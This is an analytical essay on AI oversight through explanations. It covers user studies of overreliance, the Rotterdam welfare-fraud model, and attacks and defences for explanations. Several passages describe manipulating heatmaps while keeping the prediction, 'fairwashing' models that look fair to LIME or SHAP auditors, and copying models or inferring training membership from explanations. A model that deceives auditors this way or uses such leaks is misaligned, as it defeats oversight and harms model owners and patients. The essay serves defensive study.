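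This formula doesn't account for how many bedrooms the bathrooms serve. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms raised its predicted price by 2 × $350,000 = $700,000. A sensible overseer would correct that price downwards. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't.

The published statistics allow a rough estimate of the size of this effect. For two groups of similar size,

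difference in standard deviations ≈ 2t / √(degrees of freedom)

where t is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. The harm from seeing the formula comes to about 0.19 standard deviations in the first experiment, 0.34 in the second (which used lower prices) and 2 × 3.65 / √393 = 0.37 in the fourth. These are small to moderate effects, but in the wrong direction.

The harm disappeared in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimate for every apartment before they heard of the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd apartment, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The warning improved people's corrections by about 0.34 standard deviations, and the formula no longer made a significant difference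 among participants who saw the warning.

The warning described the input without explaining the model. It resembles the driving monitor SelfOracle, which raises an alarm when a camera picture looks unfamiliar. The researchers already knew which apartments were strange, but a real system would need a detector to decide when to show the warning.

Seeing the short formula did make people better at anticipating the model's predictions, but they still caught fewer of its large mistakes. The formula was very useful to the researchers, who noticed that it overvalued bathrooms and designed the strange apartments accordingly. This would have been harder with a black-box model. I take this as evidence against showing every overseer a model's workings by default, but not against transparent models. A developer with time to look for weaknesses can use information that distracts someone who is pricing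 one apartment after another.

### Explanations that persuade

Overseers of more complex models usually get an attribution map or a written justification instead of a formula. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested both. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from a US law-school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as an average person, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the law-school questions, so the person and the AI each had a chance to correct the other's mistakes.

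The control group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, which made the comparison a strong one. Other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the program highlighted influential words with LIME, or an expert chose a telling phrase. For the law-school questions, an expert wrote a short argument. Each group had about 100 people, although the count for the law-school test is unclear. The paper also reports that only 35% of the 508 people recruited for that test passed the screening and finished, which would leave about 178 people for all five groups.

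On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Their accuracy was 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. Adding explanations of any type, including those written by experts, did not significantly improve accuracy on any task.

Averages like these can hide a change that matters for safety. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews and wrong on 8. If an explanation raised people's accuracy by 2 percentage points on the first group and lowered it by 10 on the second, overall accuracy would rise by only 0.84 × 2 − 0.16 × 10 = 0.08 points, but overseers would miss more of the AI's errors. Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the AI's answer on the beer reviews and law-school questions helped people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy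 by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people found its mistakes obvious.

The same reasoning casts doubt on many earlier successes. Bansal and colleagues list studies in which explanations improved people's accuracy, but in most of them the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one, participants looked for fake hotel reviews. They were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When an AI is that much better, anything that persuades people to agree with it will raise their score, whether or not they can recognise its errors.

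Bansal and colleagues also tried showing arguments for the two likeliest answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often, as intended, but their final accuracy didn't improve. Participants' opinions were also a poor guide to whether explanations helped. For beer reviews, 53% found this kind of explanation useful when an expert had written it and 38% when a program had, but they did no better with the expert's.

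Language models make persuasive text much easier to produce. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made users rely more on a language model's answers, both correct and incorrect. Users relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to this result.

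### When checking is easier than doing the task

Explanations have reduced overreliance in some experiments. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five studies in which 731 people had to find the way out of a maze with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI also marked its route, because checking whether the route went through a wall took much less effort than solving the maze. The marked route didn't help in easy mazes, since people could easily solve those themselves.

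Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by costs and benefits. People don't accept AI advice blindly so much as decide, perhaps without thinking about it, whether checking is worth the effort. As a simplified rule, checking pays when

chance that the AI is wrong × cost of a missed error > effort of checking

Suppose the AI is wrong once in 20 cases and each missed error creates 20 minutes of extra work for the overseer. Checking a case then saves at most one minute on average, so a sensible overseer will skip a check that takes three minutes but do it if an explanation cuts the time to 30 seconds. The studies support this reasoning about both effort and reward. Explanations that were harder to check worked less well, and higher pay for correct answers reduced overreliance.

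Under this rule, the rarer the AI's errors are, the quicker a check has to be to be worth doing. If the AI is wrong only once in 200 cases, the same check is worth at most six seconds of the overseer's time. An employer can justify a longer check by attaching a larger penalty to missed errors, and should do so where the harm falls on a patient instead of the overseer.

This account fits the law-school questions well. The explanations there were arguments, and judging whether an argument is sound takes most of the effort needed to answer the question. Only 2% of participants said they used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning on these questions, compared with 17% on the reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the difference in effort explains this gap, but they didn't test it.

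We can predict whether an explanation will help people notice an error by considering how much easier it makes checking for that error. If a heatmap of a skin lesion image shows that the classifier relied on a ruler, a doctor can immediately see the problem because rulers don't cause cancer. If the heatmap highlights the lesion, the doctor still has to make the diagnosis to find out whether the classifier is right. The heatmap therefore helps doctors check quickly for one kind of error, but only reassures them about other kinds.

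### People who can adapt

All of these experiments study one person with one decision. Vatn and Grøtan (2025), in *Cyber resilience as an organizational outcome in the age of AI*, argue that resilience depends much more on what whole organisations can do when something unexpected happens. They distinguish three theories of where resilience comes from:

- **Theory A** attributes it to technology, such as duplicate components and automatic control.
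- **Theory B** attributes it to planning, such as risk management, emergency preparation and learning from past events.
- **Theory C** attributes it to people's lasting capacity to adapt when events go beyond any plan.

The clinic with the new yellow-tinted camera shows the difference. Under Theory A, a program compares new photographs with old ones and raises an alarm if they differ. Under Theory B, the clinic has a written procedure for new equipment and a second reader on call. Under Theory C, a nurse notices that the classifier has flagged nobody all week, connects this with the camera, and has the authority to stop using the classifier even though no procedure mentions cameras.

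Vatn and Grøtan searched three databases for work on explainable AI and cyber resilience. From 138 results, they kept ten journal articles that dealt explicitly with both. Most treated explanation as a set of technical tools, and some as a way to win users' trust. The articles discussed resilience in terms of Theories A and B. A few favored flexibility, though this seems to have meant better planning.

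The sample is small, and the search would have missed studies that use other terms for the same thing. Research on automation bias, for example, rarely mentions cyber resilience. The broader claim of neglect still seems fair, because the experiments on overreliance also measure whether a person accepts an answer rather than what an organisation does next.

Vatn and Grøtan expect explanations to help most with Theories A and B, because AI is good at recognising recurring patterns. Theory C depends on imagination and on making sense of something new, which a model trained on past events can't readily supply. They suggest that a model could learn from an organisation's own record of adapting well or badly and help its staff reflect on it, but they don't test this idea.

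They also point out that people in different positions need different explanations. A data scientist wants to know which features influence the model and how an attacker might tamper with the data. An operator wants to know whether the system is reliable for the task, and the company that is liable for an accident wants assurance that AI won't disrupt its existing safety procedures. If only the specialists understand the model, they gain power over everyone else in these discussions. An overseer who doubts the system may then have a good explanation but lack the authority to act on it. The graph of prerequisites for oversight partly addresses this by requiring an overseer who can change the decision.

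### The welfare model in Rotterdam

A Dutch case shows that many of a system's faults can lie outside the model. Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to choose which welfare recipients to re-examine for possible fraud. The model combined 315 features, including age and missed appointments, and in 2019 it led to 22% of the city's fraud investigations. Rotterdam stopped using it in 2021. In 2023, journalists coordinated by Lighthouse Reports showed that it performed poorly and disproportionately selected people from vulnerable groups, such as single mothers. City officials were supposed to filter its suggestions, but this didn't prevent the problem.

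In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) asked what difference explanations could have made. They used a method from system safety engineering that maps everyone who controls a process and looks for control actions that are missing, late or harmful. For each of five hazards, they then assumed that the best possible explanations were available.

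| Hazard | What explanations could do |
|---|---|
| Poor or biased data | Prompt officials to question a feature, but not settle whether using it is legitimate |
| Officials misread or can't challenge the model's output | Show which features and cases deserve attention |
| Recipients don't know that a model selected them | Nothing, until the city tells them |
| Recipients complain late or not at all | Give them grounds for a complaint and steps they could take |
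| The model keeps selecting people whom officials have already cleared | Nothing useful; the city needs a different rule or model |

Buszydlik and colleagues conclude that explanations could reasonably reduce only two of the five hazards, apparently the second and the fourth. Even for those two, the practical obstacles are large. Some of the counterfactual explanations they generated for the model required changing as many as 70 features, which no welfare recipient could act on. The model has 315 features, so an official looking for bias in combinations of them would face 49,455 pairs. Describing a single mother took about five features, and there are roughly 25 billion sets of five. A simpler type of model wouldn't solve this, because a formula with 315 terms is also unreadable.

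The figure of two in five is weak evidence. The researchers analyzed documents rather than running an experiment, and they derived the possible hazards from their map. Someone who divided the process differently would get a different fraction, and the five hazards may not be equally serious. The argument about the third and fifth hazards is stronger because it doesn't depend on counting. An explanation of a model's reasoning can't help a person who doesn't know there is a model, and officials need only look at the file to see that they have already cleared someone.

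Comparing how often the model selected people from different groups would have been a more direct check for bias than any explanation. It requires only the model's outputs and some knowledge of who the people are. Rotterdam had built tools to make such comparisons, but the model's operators never used them. AI agents that audit language models also sometimes ignore a useful tool, though a program can run it for them. In Rotterdam, someone needed the job of running the comparison and the authority to suspend the model if the result was bad. The city's auditors had found in 2021 that nobody was clearly responsible for the whole system.

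## Explanations under attack and explanations with guarantees

An explanation can itself be one of the weaknesses that Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to guard against. An attacker can try to alter a heatmap that a doctor or monitor relies on, or learn secrets from a published explanation.

### Changing the heatmap but not the answer

*A View on Vulnerabilites* (Pachl, Langer and colleagues) gives an example in which an attacker slightly alters a CT scan. The AI's diagnosis stays the same, but the heatmap highlights a different area, which misleads a radiologist who uses the heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy. Checking the system's accuracy would not reveal the attack, because the diagnosis is still correct. The explanation has made the outcome worse, because without the heatmap the radiologist would have chosen the biopsy site from the scan alone.

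*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for this weakness. The score of a network built from ReLU components is a surface of flat pieces joined at their edges. The score is continuous across an edge, but its slope, which gradient methods report, changes abruptly. Suppose a classifier's score is the larger of a lesion's size and its texture. If size is 1.01 and texture is 1.00, the score is 1.01 and the gradient attributes it entirely to size. If the two values swap, the score stays the same, but the gradient attributes it entirely to texture.

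*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) measured the effect on three versions of CLIP. On ImageNet photographs, the alterations changed the label probabilities by at most 0.004. The overlap between the most highlighted regions before and after was 0.45 to 0.55, where 1 means identical. This score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so two regions of equal size that score 0.5 still share two thirds of their area. On Flickr30k, another set of photographs, the overlap was 0.73 to 0.87. On average, the highlighting therefore moved only partly, but in some of the published examples it shifted from a bench to the background, and an attacker needs only one picture where the shift is large.

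According to Pachl and colleagues, most attacks of this kind require knowing the model's weights and the explanation method. Insiders have this knowledge, and so does anyone who downloads an open model such as CLIP.

The attacker can also be the developer, who can train a model that discriminates against a group but looks fair when an auditor examines it with LIME or SHAP. This is possible because these methods test the model on altered inputs, many of which resemble no real case, and the model can behave differently on those. Nadeem and colleagues call the use of explanations to make an unfair model look fair "fairwashing". An auditor could avoid relying on the explanation by comparing the model's decisions about real people from different groups, as Rotterdam's unused tools could have done.

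The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists poisoned training data and backdoors as further ways to corrupt explanations.

### What a published explanation gives away

An accurate explanation can also cause harm by revealing too much. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of such leaks.

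Some of the leaks help outsiders copy a model. In the linear lesion classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single explanation reveals the whole model. Each explanation of a larger network reveals less, but explanations can still greatly reduce the number of queries needed to copy it. Milli and colleagues copied a small network for reading digits to 95% accuracy with 10 gradient explanations, compared with 1,000 answers that gave only the label. For a larger image classifier, Miura and colleagues needed 2.5 million queries with explanations to match what took 20 million without them.

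Other leaks reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the model was trained on patients with a rare disease, this reveals that the person has it. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that gradient-based explanations can reveal membership because they carry information about how close an input is to the model's decision boundary. In later tests on an image classifier, Liu and colleagues identified 2.2% to 3.7% of the training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. At these rates, an attacker testing 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members would correctly name 220 to 370 people and wrongly name 10. The attack would miss most members, but nearly everyone it named would have been in the training data.

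An explanation can also reveal private information about the person it describes, even if that person's record was never in the training data. Suppose a clinic's report on the small melanoma gives SHAP scores of −0.4 for size, 0.3 for texture and 0 for the ruler. Anyone who knows the model's weights can divide the scores by them to recover the measurements, −1, 1 and 0. Toma and Kikuchi proved that this recovery is always exact for linear models with exact SHAP scores. It is approximate for other models. Duddu and Boutet inferred people's race or sex from explanations even when the model had never received those attributes, because other features were correlated with them.

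These results don't all measure the harm that explanations do. Oksuz and colleagues argue that the right comparison is with the same attacker without the explanation, which measures the attacker's uplift. Many studies also change other parts of the attack. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested a version of their attack without explanations, and it too did much better than older methods. The amount of leakage also varies widely. When Pawelczyk and colleagues used counterfactual explanations to infer membership, they identified 5.1% of members on one set of credit data at a 1% false-alarm rate, but did little better than chance in several tests on two other datasets.

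In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested 15 explanation methods and reported up to 74.9% more membership leakage than earlier work had found. When they trained their attack in the standard way, it identified only 0.07% to 0.52% of members at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which is close to guessing. The attack became stronger when they trained it with non-members from a different source, so some of the reported leakage may reflect differences between datasets. They cut the leakage by 46.5% to 95% by limiting extreme scores, removing weak ones, adding noise and adjusting the methods' settings, but these defenses have no formal guarantee.

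Differential privacy guarantees that no single training record can have much influence on the model, by adding calibrated noise during training. Explanations computed only from such a model have the same protection. But the guarantee covers only people in the training data, so it doesn't protect the patient whose report leaks, and it doesn't stop anyone from copying the model.

### Certifying a heatmap pixel by pixel

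A defence against altered heatmaps can offer a guarantee of its own. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels of a heatmap, using any attribution method. Their program works as follows:

1. Make 100 copies of the picture and add random noise to each. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ = 0.15.
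2. Compute a heatmap for every copy.
3. In each heatmap, mark a fixed share of the pixels, such as the highest-scoring half, as important and the rest as unimportant.
4. Let the 100 heatmaps vote on each pixel. The pixel gets a label only if the program can conclude that more than 75% of all possible noisy copies would agree on it.
5. Leave every other pixel undecided.

The fourth step needs a statistical test because the 100 copies are only a sample. If exactly 75% of all possible copies would mark a certain pixel as important, at least 80 of the 100 would mark it about 15% of the time, so 80 votes are weak evidence that the true share is above 75%. At least 90 would mark it only about once in 7,300 samples. But a picture has about 50,000 pixels, so keeping the risk of any error in the whole map low requires even stronger agreement. Anani and colleagues set that risk at 0.1%.

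The vote leads to a guarantee because a small change to the picture only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. Most of the old cloud and the new one overlap, so the vote can't change much. If a share p of the copies agree and an attacker makes a change of size r, the share that still agree is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. With p = 0.75 and r = 0.05, at least 63% still agree. The share can't fall to half until r reaches

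R = σ × Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10

Below this limit, no alteration can reverse the majority for a certified pixel, including alterations nobody has invented yet. This is a stronger result than surviving a list of known attacks, but slightly weaker than the paper's claim that the certified label stays the same. If the program ran again on the altered picture, a pixel with 76% agreement could fall to 55% and become undecided, though it couldn't get the opposite label.

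The limit of 0.10 is very small. It applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values in the picture. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If they run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an attacker who changed them all equally could move each by only 0.00026, or about a fifteenth of one brightness level. The ImageNet attacks in the experiments on gradient penalties changed values by up to four levels, which by the same measure can reach about 60 times the certified limit. Anani and colleagues also tested limits of 0.17 and 0.22, but these required more noise, and most methods then left more pixels undecided.

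Certification takes at least 100 times as much computation as a single heatmap. RISE, one of the best methods in the tests, runs the classifier 6,000 times per heatmap, each time with different random parts of the picture covered, so a certified map takes 600,000 runs. At 1,000 runs a second, one picture would take ten minutes, which might be acceptable for a biopsy but not for a moving car. Because of the computation required, the study used only 100 pictures for its main results.

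*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes a way to save computation when certifying predictions. The method approximates the certificate with a faster test and limits how often that test wrongly approves an input. This limit holds on average over many inputs, so an individual approval is less certain than a real certificate.

The other drawback is that some pixels remain undecided. Anani and colleagues compared 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers. In maps computed pixel by pixel, RISE had the most certified pixels, followed by LRP. Integrated Gradients and most other gradient methods had almost none. Coarser maps from the network's last layer were generally more stable. Requiring 95% agreement instead of 75% left every pixel in every map undecided, because 100 samples were too few. If exactly 95% of all copies agreed, all 100 sampled copies would still agree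 0.6% of the time, more than the permitted 0.1%.

To check whether certified pixels were in the right place, the researchers put four pictures of different classes in a grid and had each method mark the evidence for one class. A random map would put 25% of its important pixels in the right picture. When only the top 10% of pixels were marked as important, RISE, LRP and occlusion put nearly all of them in the right picture. For RISE and LRP, removing the certified pixels also quickly reduced the classifier's confidence, as it should if the classifier relied on them.

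The same idea works for other kinds of explanation. *Certified Circuits* (2026) applies it to circuits, the groups of components inside a network that carry out a particular task. It certifies which components a search would still select after limited changes to the example data.

### Stable and wrong

A certificate guarantees that a heatmap is stable, but not that it is right. For example, a method could ignore both the picture and the model and always highlight the same circle in the middle. All 100 copies would agree on every pixel, so the whole map would earn a certificate, and no attack could change it. The map would also leak nothing about the model or the patients, so the method would get a perfect score for stability and privacy despite being useless as an explanation.

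In the study by Anani and colleagues, plain gradient maps from the last layer of several networks had the highest share of certified pixels because they showed nearly the same grid pattern for every picture. They did no better than chance in the location test. Removing the highlighted pixels still sharply reduced the classifier's confidence, probably because a grid of missing pixels disrupts classification wherever the evidence is. A map of no use to a doctor would therefore have scored well on two of the three measures.

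The problem also affects the privacy results. Ben Hmida and colleagues report that their protections made explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. But they measured usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the picture changes slightly, and the fixed circle would get the best possible score on that measure because it never changes.

*How can we trust opaque systems?* offers a way to exclude such methods. The paper separates the robustness of a single method from agreement between methods, and argues that each method must pass on its own before agreement counts for anything. To pass, a method must meet two conditions:

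- if two cases differ by less than ε, their explanations differ by less than δ
- if two cases differ by more than ε′, their explanations differ by more than δ′

A case is an input and the model's output for it. The user sets the four limits to suit the task. The fixed circle meets the first condition but fails the second. Researchers often test only the first, the one that resembles certification. The paper allows exceptions to the second, since similar heatmaps can be correct for two very different photographs of melanomas.

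A method should also explain two very different models differently, but some popular methods don't. When researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, several methods still produced much the same heatmaps. Those heatmaps must have depended mainly on the picture, like the output of an edge detector.

Even a method that meets every condition can be wrong. Suppose a program computes a perfectly faithful heatmap and then flips it from left to right. The flipped map is as stable as the original and differs between cases and models whenever the original does, but it points to the wrong side of the lesion. Comparing it with other methods would expose the error, unless they shared it. Chen and colleagues likewise warn that a very stable map can point to a misleading region.

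*How can we trust opaque systems?* accepts that consistency doesn't ensure correctness, but argues that consistency is generally the only way to make explanations more trustworthy, because nobody knows the right explanation. I think this is too pessimistic, because planted shortcuts and direct tests, such as cropping out the ruler, provide evidence about whether an explanation is right. Consistency is mainly useful for rejecting bad methods.

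Sometimes stability and usefulness conflict. Nadeem and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that a robust explanation can't always tell people how to change a decision. Suppose a model flags any reading between −1 and 1. The smallest change that avoids the flag is to lower a reading near −1 or raise one near 1. If the advice changes gradually from lowering to raising, at some reading in between it must recommend no change, which leaves the person flagged. Advice that switched suddenly would be more helpful but less stable. The conflict doesn't arise for simple linear models, and the inputs that cause it may be rare in practice.

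### Secrecy, internal use and simpler models

One defence against all these attacks is to show explanations to fewer people. Pachl and colleagues recommend disclosing only what users need, restricting detailed explanations to authorised staff, and adding digital signatures that reveal tampering. A signature would show that someone had edited a finished heatmap, but it wouldn't help the radiologist with the altered scan, because the system itself computed and signed the misleading map.

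Secrecy also offers incomplete protection. Oksuz and colleagues point out that an outsider can often work out approximate explanations from a model's answers alone, and that a patient's report can leak after a legitimate recipient shares or stores it. They recommend treating such reports as sensitive data and limiting who can access them and how long they are kept. Secrecy does greater harm to the people the system judges. A welfare recipient in Rotterdam needed an explanation to challenge being flagged as suspicious by the model, and secrecy would have denied them one. Article 13 also limits how much a provider can withhold from the organisations that use a high-risk system.

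Using explanations only inside the developer's organisation avoids more of the risk, because outsiders can learn little from them. It still allows some of the uses with the best evidence, such as finding shortcuts before release and investigating failures afterwards. The developer can also wait the ten minutes that a certified map takes. But a monitor that uses heatmaps remains exposed even if no outsider sees them, since an attacker can still alter the input pictures. Internal use also offers no protection against a developer who wants to mislead an auditor.

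The third reply is to use a model simple enough to read directly. The explanation is then the model itself, a formula or decision tree, so nobody can alter the explanation without altering the decisions. Nadeem and colleagues favour this approach where it is possible. They trained a decision tree with nine nodes to detect malicious network traffic. Its accuracy, averaged over malicious and harmless traffic, was 83.6%, compared with 86.4% for a more complex model.

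Both models in that comparison relied on two shortcuts, the time a connection began and a port number that computers usually assign arbitrarily. After the researchers removed these features, the complex model's accuracy fell to 74.4% and the tree's to 58.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The gap between the models therefore grew from 3 percentage points to about 16. The tree did make the shortcuts easy to see, since both features appeared in its few rules.

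Simple models aren't necessarily harder to attack either. Small changes to an input can mislead a decision tree, and outsiders can sometimes reconstruct a tree exactly from its counterfactual explanations. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) tested a concept bottleneck model, which identifies named features, such as a bird's wing colour, and then chooses the species from those features alone. On a standard set of bird photographs, randomised smoothing didn't consistently certify robustness to larger changes for this model than for an ordinary network, and for one kind of change the ordinary network generally did better.
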